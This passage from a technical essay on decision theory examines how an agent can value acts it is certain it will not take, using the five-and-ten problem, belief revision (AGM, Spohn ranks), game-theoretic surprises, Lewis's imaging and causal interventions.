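This guarantees that the $10 has a value, but the value may be worthless. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.99 to always taking the $5 and receiving $5. It gives the remaining 0.01 to a random universe, where it takes each bill half the time and receives −90, 5 or 10 with equal probability whichever bill it takes. Taking the $10 has probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, all of it from the random universe, where the average payoff is (−90 + 5 + 10)/3 = −25. So the value of taking the $10 is

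0.005 × (−25)/0.005 = −25.

The $5 is worth (0.99 × 5 − 0.005 × 25)/0.995, or about 4.85, so the agent takes it. Each day that it takes the $5 and receives $5, the odds on the random universe fall by a factor of six. After ten days that universe has a probability of about 1.7 in ten billion, but taking the $10 is still worth −25, because the random universe is the only hypothesis in which the agent takes it. If the designer had listed a payoff of 100 instead of −90, the $10 would have been worth about 38 and the agent would have taken it on the first day.

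### What the agent may fail to learn

Joint AIXI gives every finite history positive probability, so its conditional predictions are always defined. Wyeth and Hutter show that it may still fail to learn a simple environment in which each percept repeats the agent's action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI gives to the correct percept never settles near 1. No program can generate such a sequence. AIXI's beliefs don't have this problem, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and its actions alone don't change the weights of its hypotheses.

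The beliefs in the theorem give some probability to the sequence stopping, as happens when a program runs forever without producing another symbol. Wyeth and Hutter's positive result concerns a normalised version, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. In any deterministic environment, the normalised probability of the correct percept approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes. Together, the two results imply that in the copying environment, the original predictor's probability for the wrong percept becomes negligible, and its probability for the correct percept falls short of 1 because it gives the rest to the sequence stopping.

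Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with random percepts, but they leave the question open. They also don't know how Joint AIXI would behave in practice. In the theorem, an adversary can choose the actions, but Joint AIXI's actions come from its own policy, which might never produce a harmful sequence.

A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that embedded agents whose prior has a "grain of truth" (positive weight on the true universe) converge on correct predictions with probability 1. Their total expected error is also limited. If the true universe has a prior weight of 1/1,024, for example, the total expected error over the agent's whole life is at most 10 bits.

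But that total weights each error by how often the error would come up in the true universe. If the agent never takes the $10 in that universe, its mistakes about the $10 add nothing to the total, however large they are. An agent that always takes the $5 and values the $10 at −25 can therefore make nearly perfect predictions about everything it will do and see.

In some games, such mistakes do little harm. Meulemans and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer about repeated games in which players see every move and know how their payoffs depend on the moves. If ordinary Bayesian players' priors have a grain of truth, the players end up behaving almost as in a Nash equilibrium, even if they are wrong about moves that never occur. This guarantee does not extend to agents that have to learn their payoffs. For such agents, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies,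 in any environment, can be best responses to beliefs that the agents' experience never contradicts, and this includes the policy of always taking the $5. They add that joint beliefs may make the problem worse, since the agent can treat any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

Deliberate experiments can free an agent from some of these traps. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* recommends Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. If an agent with separate beliefs gives forgery a probability of 0.8 and maximises expected payoff, it values the $10 at $2 and never tries it. With Thompson sampling, it has about an 89% chance of trying the $10 within ten draws. Meulemans and colleagues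 caution that random experiments can permanently incapacitate an agent, and they have not yet adapted the method to embedded agents.

If an agent's policy is deterministic and its self-predictions converge on the truth, the probability it assigns to every other action still approaches 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use limit conditionals to define an exact equilibrium. In one version, the value of any action the agent never takes comes entirely from a distribution they assume, just as it came from Q in the proof that trembles can justify any prediction about what an untaken action would lead to.

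### When the agent learns that it will not explore

Random exploration also keeps the probability of every action positive, but *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a case where this fails. The agent starts with accurate beliefs about its own behaviour, including its small chance of exploring, then receives an observation that may reveal whether it will explore this time.

Suppose the agent explores 1% of the time, and when it explores, it picks either bill with equal probability. Before the observation, each bill has a probability of at least 0.005, so the agent can correctly value them at 5 and 10. If it then learns that it will not explore, the bill it would leave when not exploring has probability 0 again. It could ignore the observation, but it would also lose anything else the observation revealed about the world. In the comments on the post, one reader calls this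 use of exploration "a hack". The reader argues that in a problem with many rounds, an agent explores to learn something it can use later, whereas here it explores only to make a single choice well defined.

The grain of uncertainty rules out this case, because it requires positive probabilities after every history, including one that contains the signal "no exploration". The agent must therefore keep some doubt about the signal. If it is certain to take the $5 whenever the signal is right, then it takes the $10 after this signal only if the signal is wrong. If only damaged circuits produce wrong signals, the $10 is once again worth −90, however reliable the signal is.

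## Belief revision for agents that disbelieve their own alternatives

An agent that is sure it will take the $5 can still ask what it would believe if it turned out to have taken the $10, even though this supposition contradicts what it believes. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how a person should respond to information that contradicts her beliefs. Their theory of belief revision deals mainly with what she believes outright and which beliefs she should give up to accept the new information.

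### Giving up the least entrenched belief

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the main postulates for revising such a set:

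- Success: the agent accepts the new information.
- Consistency: its new beliefs are consistent, unless the information contradicts itself.
- Vacuity: if the information doesn't contradict its old beliefs, the agent adds it, along with whatever follows, and gives up nothing.
- Extensionality: the wording of the information makes no difference.

Critics object to Success because a person may find some statements too implausible to accept on any evidence. But an agent evaluating an act has to be able to suppose that it performs the act, so it needs Success.

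The postulates require little when new information contradicts the agent's beliefs. An agent could respond to every contradiction by discarding all its beliefs and keeping only the new information and its logical consequences. This rule satisfies all eight AGM postulates, including two about learning several things at once. But an agent that followed this rule would forget what the $10 bill is worth as soon as it supposed that it would take the bill.

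Gärdenfors therefore added an ordering of beliefs by "entrenchment". When the agent has to give up beliefs, it gives up the least entrenched ones first. Huber (2014) explains in *Belief Revision I* that to accept A, the agent keeps only the beliefs that are more entrenched than its belief that A is false, then adds A and draws the consequences. Any ordering that meets five conditions produces a rule that satisfies all eight postulates, and every such rule comes from one of these orderings. The postulates therefore give no basis for choosing among them.

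### Five-and-ten with ranks

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, also from the 1980s, put numbers on entrenchment. A ranking function κ gives each world a whole number that measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it, with 0 for worlds it doesn't disbelieve. At least one world has rank 0. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. An agent believes a statement if the statement's negation has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the better entrenched the belief. Conditional ranks follow the rule

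κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

This is the ratio formula with subtraction in place of division. One can read rank n as a probability of the order of εⁿ, where ε is infinitesimal, and dividing powers of ε means subtracting their exponents. A disbelieved act has a positive rank, which the agent can subtract.

Suppose an agent has left genuine $10 bills on the table a thousand times while its circuits and reasoning were in order. It now believes that it is sane, that this bill is worth $10, and that when it is sane it leaves bills worth $10. If it supposes that it takes the bill, it has to give up at least one of these beliefs. The table gives ranks for three agents, each of which would give up a different belief.

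| World | Payoff | Gives up its sanity | Gives up the bill's value | Gives up its habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $5, sane, bill genuine | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes $10, insane, bill genuine | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes $10, sane, bill forged | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Takes $10, sane, bill genuine | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Value of taking the $10** | | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the first column of ranks, forgery has rank 2, while insanity and taking the $10 each have rank 1. For this agent, "the bill is worth $10" is therefore better entrenched than "I am sane". Given that it takes the $10, insanity has rank 1 − 1 = 0 and forgery has rank 2 − 1 = 1. The agent concludes that if it took the bill, it would be insane but would have $10, so it takes the bill. If sanity is instead better entrenched than the bill's value, the agent repeats the self-confirming error by concluding that the bill would be a forgery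 and taking the $5.

The agent that would give up its sanity gets the right answer only because insanity carries no penalty here. If insanity comes from the usual $100 circuit damage, that agent values the $10 at −90, while the agent that would give up its belief about its habit still values it at 10.

Ranks are also coarser than the infinitesimal probabilities they resemble. If a harmless slip and circuit damage both have rank 1, their ranks don't show how much more likely one is than the other, and the agent's choice depends on that ratio. If the agent can prove from its own code that it takes the $5, a designer may give the alternative an infinite rank, the usual rank for contradictions. The rule then requires subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined, like 0/0.

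### Revising a second time

An agent that learns its own decision and then supposes the opposite has to revise its beliefs twice. Huber points out that the original AGM theory can't handle this. The agent starts with beliefs and an entrenchment ordering, but the first revision produces only new beliefs, with no ordering to guide the second.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997. One requires that if two pieces of information contradict each other, learning the first and then the second leaves the agent with the same beliefs as learning only the second. An agent that decides to take the $5 and then supposes taking the $10 would therefore reach the same conclusion as it would have before deciding. The postulate can also require an agent to discard too much. If the agent learns in a single message that it will take the $5 and that the $10 bill is forged, it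 must discard both claims when it supposes that it takes the $10.

Spohn's way of updating ranks preserves the earlier judgement more directly. Suppose an undecided agent gives rank 0 both to taking the $5 and to taking a genuine $10 while sane, rank 2 to taking the $10 while insane, and rank 3 to taking a forgery. When it decides on the $5, it adds the same number, say 4, to the rank of every world in which it takes the $10. Those worlds now have ranks 4, 6 and 7, but conditional on taking the $10, they have ranks 0, 2 and 3, as before. The agent can reverse the update if it changes its mind, and it can still see that the $10 was the better choice. An agent with a Popper function would lose that judgement if it conditioned on its decision in the usual way. However, Spohn's update also preserves any bad conditional ranks the agent had before deciding.

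### What to believe after a move that rationality excludes

Game theorists have argued at length about which belief an agent should give up after a surprise. The following game is a shortened version of one in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002). Alice's payoff is listed first.

| Turn | Payoffs if the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|
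| 1. Alice | 1, 0 | Bob's turn |
| 2. Bob | 0, 2 | Alice's second turn |
| 3. Alice | 3, 1 | The game ends with 2, 4 |

By backward induction, Alice would stop at turn 3 to get 3 rather than 2. Bob would therefore stop at turn 2 to get 2 rather than 1, so Alice stops at once and gets 1.

Suppose Alice continues anyway. If Bob concludes that she is irrational, he may think she will continue again. If he assigns probability q to this, continuing is worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × 4 = 1 + 3q to him, which is more than 2 if q is above 1/3. So he may continue. If Alice foresees this, she can get 3 by continuing and then stopping, so the move that seemed irrational was a good one.

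Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *On Tolerance Analysis of Games with Belief Revision* (2013) reports that Robert Stalnaker accepts the proof as formally correct but objects that Aumann's framework doesn't allow for belief revision. If Bob knows that Alice is rational, he can't be wrong about it, so nothing in the model describes him changing his mind. In Stalnaker's models, players have beliefs that may be false and policies for revising them. *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information* (Clausing, 2004) likewise finds that backward induction need not follow even if the players start with a true common belief in one another's rationality.

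Samet (1993), in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, objects to something else in the standard models, which give each player a complete strategy in every state of the world. If Alice stops at once, Bob never moves, so nothing that happens makes "Bob would stop" true rather than "Bob would continue". The modeller has to stipulate one or the other. In Samet's models, a state records only the moves that players actually make. He derives their strategies from what they think they would know under various hypotheses. To do this, he uses a function that takes a player's actual state of mind and a hypothesis and returns a hypothetical state of mind. The function has to meet two conditions:

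- The player considers the hypothesis possible in the hypothetical state of mind.
- If she already considers the hypothesis possible, her state of mind stays the same.

Neither condition restricts what else she would believe if a hypothesis she had ruled out were true. Samet shows that common knowledge of rationality is then compatible with any equilibrium path, including ones that backward induction excludes. To guarantee backward induction, he needs hypotheses about hypotheses. Alice has to think that if she continued, Bob would choose rationally and would also think that she would choose rationally if he continued. Samet also proves that players who reason this way must think that someone would have been irrational if the game left the predicted path. So Bob would regard Alice's first move as a mistake but still expect her next one to be rational, much as Selten's players do after a slip.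 *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning* (Halpern, 1999) shows that standard operators for knowledge and counterfactuals can express the same reasoning.

In Battigalli and Siniscalchi's account, Bob explains the surprise differently. A player "strongly believes" something if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain until the evidence contradicts it. Suppose Bob strongly believes that Alice is rational. When she continues, he infers that she expected him to continue too, because she could gain only if he did. A rational Alice would stop at turn 3, so Bob stops at turn 2. If Alice foresees this, she stops at once. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that enough layers of such reasoning produce the backward-induction outcome in every finite game in which players see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two endings.

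In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea, 2004), players keep their belief in rationality and change their beliefs about one another's preferences as little as possible. For example, Bob might conclude that Alice would rather have him stop than stop first herself, while still thinking that she prefers 3 to 2.

These writers disagree about which of Bob's beliefs is least entrenched. He can't strongly believe both that Alice is rational and that she expects him to stop, because her continuing is compatible with either belief but not with both. The agent with the two bills has the same problem with "I am sane" and "the bill is worth $10" if it keeps its belief about its habit. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe their policy of holding on to rationality as a strong assumption, and they don't claim it is always right. Their result also depends on a model that includes every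 belief a player might have. If a modeller leaves out the states of mind in which a rational Alice would continue, Bob's strong belief in her rationality doesn't constrain what he believes once she continues, and he may continue too.

### Learning of an act and bringing it about

Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, distinguishes what a player's alternative choices would cause from how other people's unexpected choices would change her beliefs. Suppose Alice is rational. If she continued at turn 1, she would still have the same goals and would stop at turn 3. But if Bob learned that she had continued, he might reasonably conclude that she was irrational and would continue again. Both claims can be true because what Bob would infer from her move is separate from what the move would cause.

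Stalnaker finds that game theorists sometimes confuse causal influence with evidence. When players choose separately, one player's choice can't influence another's. Some definitions also require that learning one player's choice gives an observer no evidence about another's. That doesn't follow, since separate choices can have a common cause.

Stalnaker also quotes Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, who wrote that events of probability 0 matter in games but are irrelevant in decision problems. He calls this difference an accident of how theorists formulated the two subjects. The five-and-ten problem supports his view, since it has only one player and depends entirely on an event of probability 0.

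His distinction shows a limit of using belief revision to choose actions. AGM and ranking functions describe what an agent would believe if it learned that it had taken the $10. In the cosmic ray example, they therefore give taking the $10 a value of −90, but the agent needs the causal value, 10.

### Conditioning on one's own strategy

Battigalli and Siniscalchi leave players' beliefs about themselves out of their model. Di Tillio, Halpern and Samet (2014), in *Conditional belief types*, include these beliefs, so that a player can condition on a strategy she is certain she won't use. Their models contain several "types" of each player, each a complete state of mind that includes certainty about her own strategy. An axiom they call echo requires that, when a player conditions on another strategy, her probabilities are a weighted average of the probabilities in the types that have it. She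 is thus asking what she would believe if she were the sort of player who uses that strategy.

In a simplified version of an example from Di Tillio and colleagues, a player can take a sure payoff of 2 or bet on whether her opponent goes left or right. A correct bet pays 5 on left and 6 on right, and a wrong bet pays nothing. She thinks left and right are equally likely, which would make the bets worth 2.5 and 3. But conditional on betting on left, she gives left a probability of only 0.3, so that bet is worth 1.5. Conditional on betting on right, she gives right a probability of 0.2, so that bet is worth 1.2. She takes the 2 and counts as rational in the model. Di Tillio and colleagues treat independence, the condition that her beliefs about her opponent are the same whatever she does, as a separate assumption. Under it, one of the bets would always be worth at least 2.7. Without it, her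 conditional beliefs can keep her from a better option, as in the five-and-ten problem.

Echo does restrict the error. Suppose that every type of the agent values the $5 at 5, and that every type that takes the $10 is rational. Each type that takes the $10 must value it at 5 or more, or it would take the $5 instead, so any average of those values is also at least 5. An agent that satisfies echo can therefore rate the $10 below the $5 only if it thinks it might be irrational if it took the $10.

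One possible remedy is for an agent to apply Battigalli and Siniscalchi's policy to itself and never give up the belief that it is rational. But this policy goes wrong when the alternative really is bad. Suppose the robot that could try to jump between two roofs would almost certainly fall. If it assumes that it jumps and is still rational, it must also assume that it has good reason to jump, so it rates jumping at least as highly as staying put. To avoid this, it has to believe that jumping would be irrational. An agent stuck with the $5 likewise believes that taking the $10 would be irrational. Whether an agent should give up its belief in its own rationality therefore depends on which act is better, but the agent is still trying to work that out.

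### Where an ordering could come from

Gärdenfors held that beliefs with more explanatory power are more entrenched, so a person should generally keep a law of nature and give up a single fact. By this standard, the agent correctly keeps the general belief "genuine $10 bills are worth $10" and gives up "I will take the $5". But the standard works badly for the agent's belief about its habit. "When I am sane, I leave $10 bills" is also general and explains a thousand observations, while "my circuits are sound today" is a single fact. The agent should therefore give up the belief that its circuits are sound, and if repairs cost $100, it will value the $10 bill at −$90.

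*Belief Revision* notes that orderings like Gärdenfors's and Spohn's might be fixed by logic or might reflect personal preferences. The AGM postulates don't fix the ordering, since they allow any that meets the five conditions. If the ordering reflects preference, a programmer who chooses it has as much freedom as one who types in a value for the missing act.

Entrenchment therefore mostly restates the need for information that the axioms of probability leave out, though in a more convenient form. A designer only has to say which of a few beliefs an agent should give up first, which is easier than dividing an infinitesimal probability 99 to 1. The ordering also separates beliefs, such as those about the bill, the circuits and the agent's habits, that a single number for the act would combine.

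In *Causality, Counterfactuals, and Belief*, Huber (2023) proposes a "royal rule" that ties an agent's conditional beliefs to what is normal in the world. On his account, what would normally be true if the agent took the $10 depends on what one holds fixed. For causal counterfactuals, he holds fixed the causal structure and everything causally upstream of the act. The state of the agent's circuits and whether the bill is genuine are both upstream, so the agent keeps its beliefs about both and values the $10 at 10. For "backtracking" counterfactuals, which reason from an act to its likely causes, he holds fixed only the causal structure. The circuits may then turn out to be damaged, and the value can fall to −90. To get 10, the agent has to know what lies upstream of its act, which it can't learn from a ranking of its beliefs by firmness.

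## Supposing an act by moving to the nearest world

An agent that is certain it will take the $5 assigns zero probability to every world in which it takes the $10, so it cannot condition on taking the $10. With imaging, the agent can still suppose an act by shifting the probability of each world to the most similar world in which it performs that act. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the method in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976), while studying the probabilities of "if" sentences.

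### How imaging moves probability

For a world w and an act A, let w_A be the world most similar to w in which the agent does A. If the agent already does A in w, then w_A is w itself. The probability of B after imaging on A is

P_A(B) = the sum of P(w) over every world w for which B is true in w_A.

*Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann 2017) repeats a small example of Lewis's. Three worlds have probability 1/3 each. A is true in the first two, and the second is the nearest A-world to the third. Conditioning on A discards the third world and leaves the others with 1/2 each. Imaging on A moves the third world's probability to the second, so the first keeps 1/3 and the second ends up with 2/3. Lewis regarded both as minimal changes. Conditioning preserves the ratios between the A-worlds' probabilities, while imaging moves no probability further than it has to.

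The formula involves no division, and the probability of A doesn't appear in it. Lewis requires only that A be possible, so that there is some world to move to. An agent can therefore image on an act it is certain it won't perform.

Sometimes no single world is nearest. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, asks what would have happened if he had tossed one of the coins in his pocket. It might have landed heads or tails, and no fact about the actual world seems to settle which. Peter Gärdenfors dealt with such cases in *Imaging and conditionalization* (1982) by letting a world divide its probability among several others. If T_A(w, v) is the share of w's probability that goes to the A-world v, then

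P_A(v) = the sum over all worlds w of P(w) × T_A(w, v).

The shares from each world add up to 1. For example, half the probability of a world in which the coin stays in the pocket could move to a heads world and half to a tails world.

### The two bills and the two boxes

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the $5 but thinks there is a 10% chance that the $10 bill is a forgery.

| World | Probability | Nearest world in which it takes the $10 | Payoff there |
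|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $5, the other bill is genuine | 0.9 | Takes $10, bill is genuine | 10 |
| Takes $5, the other bill is forged | 0.1 | Takes $10, bill is forged | 0 |

Taking the $10 has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the agent takes it and was wrong to be certain that it wouldn't. The ratio formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 for this act.

The value of 9 comes from the agent's beliefs about the bill on the table, and the agent can check the bill without taking it. If an inspection raised the probability of forgery to 0.6, the value would fall to 4. The axioms for Popper functions allow an agent to be nearly sure that the bill is genuine and still expect a forgery if it takes the bill. Imaging rules this out as long as the nearest world keeps the bill as it is. Imaging also works the same way whether the agent was certain from the start that it wouldn't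 take the bill or became certain by deciding, so the agent doesn't need to save a copy of its earlier beliefs.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain it will take one box, and trusts the predictor to be 99% accurate, assigns probability 0.99 to the opaque box being full. In the nearest world where it takes both boxes, the opaque box has the same contents, because the predictor has already either filled it or left it empty. Taking both is then worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, compared with $990,000 for taking one.

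| Probability of taking one box | Imaging: one box | Imaging: both | Conditioning: one box | Conditioning: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,000 | Undefined |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0 | $10,000 | $11,000 | Undefined | $11,000 |

Under imaging, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in every row. An agent that starts out certain it will take one box therefore changes its mind, whereas conditioning would give it no reason to.

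In the middle row, imaging and the ratio formula give different values even though both acts have positive probability, so imaging fails the second test for a repair. Its supporters don't mind, because they think the ratio formula applies to a different question.

### Two kinds of supposition

According to Joyce, EDT and CDT both weigh worlds by their probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act, but they use different kinds of supposition. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) illustrates the difference with a watch. Learning that you own a Rolex rather than a Timex gives you evidence that you are rich, but bringing it about that you own a Rolex makes you poorer. Conditioning corresponds to the first kind of supposition and imaging to the second. Joyce thinks choice calls for the second, because evaluating an act means asking "what would happen were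 it to be done".

Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* sets out the main versions of CDT. Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version (1978) multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that the outcome would result if the agent performed the act. This is the same as Lewis's imaging if every world has a single nearest alternative. Otherwise, it can badly misvalue an act. In Gallow's example, someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is unsettled how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false in every world. Both get probability 0, so the bet's value is 0 and accepting it is as good as declining. General imaging gives each result probability 1/2 and values the bet at −$99.50.

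In 1981 Lewis proposed a version based on "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a full account of how outcomes depend on the agent's acts. The agent calculates the value of an act given each hypothesis and averages the results, using its probabilities for the hypotheses:

value of A = the sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × (expected value given A and K).

Schwarz points out that this formula works only where the conditional probabilities are defined. It therefore fails for zero-probability acts if the agent calculates those probabilities with the ratio formula, as does the CDT formula of Everitt and colleagues. But on Lewis's account, a hypothesis specifies the chance each outcome would have if the agent performed the act, so the agent can use those chances directly. Howard Sobel and Joyce avoid the difficulty with general imaging, which takes the shares T_A(w, v) as given.

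### Interventions in causal models

Computer scientists and statisticians often represent the same kind of supposition as an intervention in a causal model. A causal model contains variables and equations that show how some of them determine others. To intervene on a variable, one replaces the equation that normally determines it with a new value and leaves the other equations alone. Fusco notes that Judea Pearl analyses imaging on an act as conditioning on a special statement, do(A), which means roughly that something sets the act from outside.

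For the two bills, let T be 1 if the agent takes the $10 and 0 if it takes the $5, and let G be 1 if the $10 bill is genuine and 0 if it is forged. The model could contain these equations:

T := 0

money := 5 × (1 − T) + 10 × T × G.

The first equation describes the agent's program, which takes the $5. Replacing it with T := 1 leaves money = 10 × G, so if the bill is genuine with probability 0.9, taking the $10 has an expected value of $9. Intervening and imaging agree here because neither changes whether the bill is genuine.

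However, the second equation already includes what happens when T is 1, which the agent is certain never occurs. Suppose a designer replaced it with

money := 5 × (1 − T) + 10 × T × (1 − G).

This equation fits everything the agent expects to happen equally well, but values the $10 at 1. The same gap appears if the model uses probabilities instead of exact equations. The standard calculation, when nothing but the act and G affects the payoff, is

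P(money given do(T = 1)) = the sum over g of P(g) × P(money given G = g and T = 1).

The intervention lets the agent use its ordinary probabilities for G, but the agent still needs the probability of each payoff given G and an act it never performs. As with Lewis's formula, the agent has to get that probability from another source, perhaps from what other people received for their $10 bills.

### Which world is nearest

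Imaging has a similar gap, because its formula doesn't define which worlds count as nearest. If an agent gives all its probability to one world, a designer can choose any world in which the agent takes the $10 as the nearest, and so give that act any value it has in the model. Schwarz shows that the general version constrains little unless T_A is specified further. Setting T_A(w, v) to P(v given A) turns imaging back into conditioning, which is undefined for zero-probability acts. If T_A(w, v) is P(v), supposing the act leaves every probability unchanged, including the probability that the agent performs it.

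Ordinary judgements about what would happen also depend on what people hold fixed. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) adapts an example from Frank Jackson. Two people stand on a tall building with no safety net. One says the other would die if he jumped. The other replies that he has no wish to die, so there would be a net if he jumped. The first speaker holds the missing net fixed, and the second holds his own motives fixed. The two judgements correspond to Huber's causal and backtracking counterfactuals, which value the $10 at 10 and −90 respectively in the cosmic ray example.

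Lewis proposed a general ordering in 1979 that usually favours the first speaker. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes the nearest worlds as matching the actual one until the act or shortly before it, then diverging smoothly to allow the act, and obeying the actual laws afterwards. This ordering is better than typing in a value for the $10, because one rule covers every act and the agent can't choose whatever explanation makes an alternative look bad. But it needs support from outside the formalism, as does an ordering of beliefs by entrenchment.

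It is also hard to decide how early the nearest world should begin to differ from the actual one. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* retells Jonathan Bennett's story of a dam that bursts and sweeps cars off a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road then, nobody would have died. Nor would anyone have investigated why cars had suddenly vanished, so the nearest world must differ early enough that the cars never arrived. Likewise, if the agent's hand is already moving towards the $5, a sensible alternative has the hand start in another direction. The earlier the difference begins, the more other things may have to change, perhaps including the agent's reasons or circuits.

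Some later events should stay fixed as well. Suppose you decline to bet on heads, and a fair coin then lands heads. If your betting would not have affected the toss, it seems you would have won. Before the toss, the chance of winning was 1/2, so chances at the time of the act don't always give the right shares. To know which later events to keep fixed, the agent needs to know what its act influences. Schwarz concludes that ordinary facts heavily constrain what would have happened under a supposition, but that we do not know how.

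### Acts that the past and the laws rule out

If the laws of nature are deterministic and an agent takes the $5, the past and the laws together guarantee that it does so. Every world in which it takes the $10 therefore has a different past or breaks an actual law. Lewis's ordering allows a small violation of law, often called a miracle. Cian Dorr prefers to keep the laws and change the past, back to the beginning of the universe. Neither change would normally affect the value of a $10 bill, but Arif Ahmed devised bets in which it matters which change we suppose.

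Kment analyses a version in which an agent can raise its arm or keep it down. Let P be the statement that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that the arm stays down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent is certain of determinism. If it keeps its arm down, P is true and it gains $1. If it raises its arm, P is false and it loses $1. It should therefore keep its arm down. But under Lewis's ordering, the agent treats P as fixed, because P concerns yesterday and the laws that actually hold. If P has probability p, raising the arm is worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10. An agent that is certain it will keep its arm down has p = 1, so it compares $10 with $1, raises its arm, and loses $1. If it is certain it will raise its arm, it compares −$1 with −$10 and still raises it. Imaging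 gives both acts a value, but the agent could never have received the $10, because P is false if it raises its arm.

Dorr's ordering handles this bet correctly but fails on another. In Gallow's example, an agent is certain that the universe began in a particular state c. Bet a pays $10 if the universe began in c and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if it began in c and $11 otherwise. The agent should take bet a. But if the agent is certain that it will take bet a, the nearest world in which it takes bet b began in a different state, so bet b appears to be worth $11. A bet on whether any law is ever broken raises the same problem for Lewis's ordering.

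Adam Elga proved a more general result, which Fusco sets out. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent is confident is true. Let H be the proposition that the past was such that, if D is true, the agent raises its hand. The agent faces two choices about raising its hand. In the first, raising it wins a prize if D is true, and not raising it wins the same prize if D is false. In the second, the agent gets a large sum if H is true, whether or not it raises its hand, and a small bonus for not raising it. Defenders of CDT want the agent to raise its hand in the first choice but not in the second, because H is about the past, which is settled. Suppose that imaging, like conditioning, gives no probability to impossible combinations.

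1. To prefer raising the hand in the first choice, the agent must think D more probable if it raises its hand than not-D is if it doesn't.
2. If it raises its hand, D can be true only if H is, so H is at least as probable as D.
3. If it doesn't raise its hand, H can be true only if D is false, so H is at most as probable as not-D.
4. H is therefore more probable if the agent raises its hand than if it doesn't. If the large sum is large enough compared with the bonus, the agent raises its hand in the second choice too.

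Elga's argument compares values calculated from the same starting beliefs. Fusco replies that the agent need not use the same probabilities for both choices, since these can shift during deliberation, as in Skyrms's account. The verdict then depends on the probabilities the agent has reached by deliberating.

Gallow instead rejects the assumption that everything true under a supposition must fit into one possible world. He uses one causal model to find that no law would have been broken if the agent had acted differently. He uses another to find that the universe would still have begun in the same state. In each model, intervening on the act does not change the other variable. Bet a is then worth $10 and bet b is worth $1, as they should be. The drawback is that the agent can't combine the two conclusions, because together they imply that it performed its actual act.

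*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* extends this point with another bet. Under Gallow's theory, the agent should accept a bet that no law is broken, and also a bet that the universe began in state c. But the theory yields no recommendation about a single deal that pays $2 if both are true, $1 if only one is and nothing if neither is, because no permitted model contains the act and both facts. This is a serious gap in a general theory of choice, but it doesn't affect an agent choosing between two bills whose payoffs depend on neither fact.

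Kment changes the decision rule so that the agent considers worlds that match the actual one in every fact its decision doesn't affect, and assumes that the act is compatible with those facts. The agent then averages the values that EDT and CDT give the act, weighting EDT's by the probability that those facts determine its act and CDT's by the probability that they don't. In the arm case, EDT correctly values raising the arm at −1 and keeping it down at 1. But if the agent is certain that it will keep its arm down, raising it has probability 0, and the ratio formula no longer gives the −1. So if the agent is also sure that its act is determined, Kment's rule leads back to the original division by zero. A Popper function can supply the missing value in this case, because if the agent still believes in determinism when it supposes that it raises its arm, P must be false under that supposition.

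### When the agent's code fixes its act

The laws of nature and the past could have been different, but a program's output follows logically from its code and input. No possible world has the same program give a different output on the same input. If the agent treats its code and input as essential to being that agent, there is no nearest world where it acts differently, and imaging gives no answer.

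The agent can still suppose that its body takes the $10 if it lets something else differ. Suppose damage costs the usual $100 to repair, and an identical twin runs the same program in another room.

| What differs in the nearest world | Value of taking the $10 | Does the twin also take the $10? |
|---|---|---|
| A stray signal moves the arm after the program outputs "$5" | 10 | No |
| A bit flips in memory, which counts as damage | −90 | No |
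| The programmer wrote a different program for both agents | 10 | Yes |

The first two differences could be almost equally small physically, yet they change the value of the act by $100. Lewis's ordering favours late differences, which supports the stray signal and rules out the different program. That suits a choice between two bills, but in the twin prisoner's dilemma it leads the agent to assume that its twin's act stays the same, so the agent defects. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to suppose that the shared computation has a different output, which would change both acts. But no possible world contains that difference, so imaging can't determine what else would change.

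## When conditional and causal evaluations must agree

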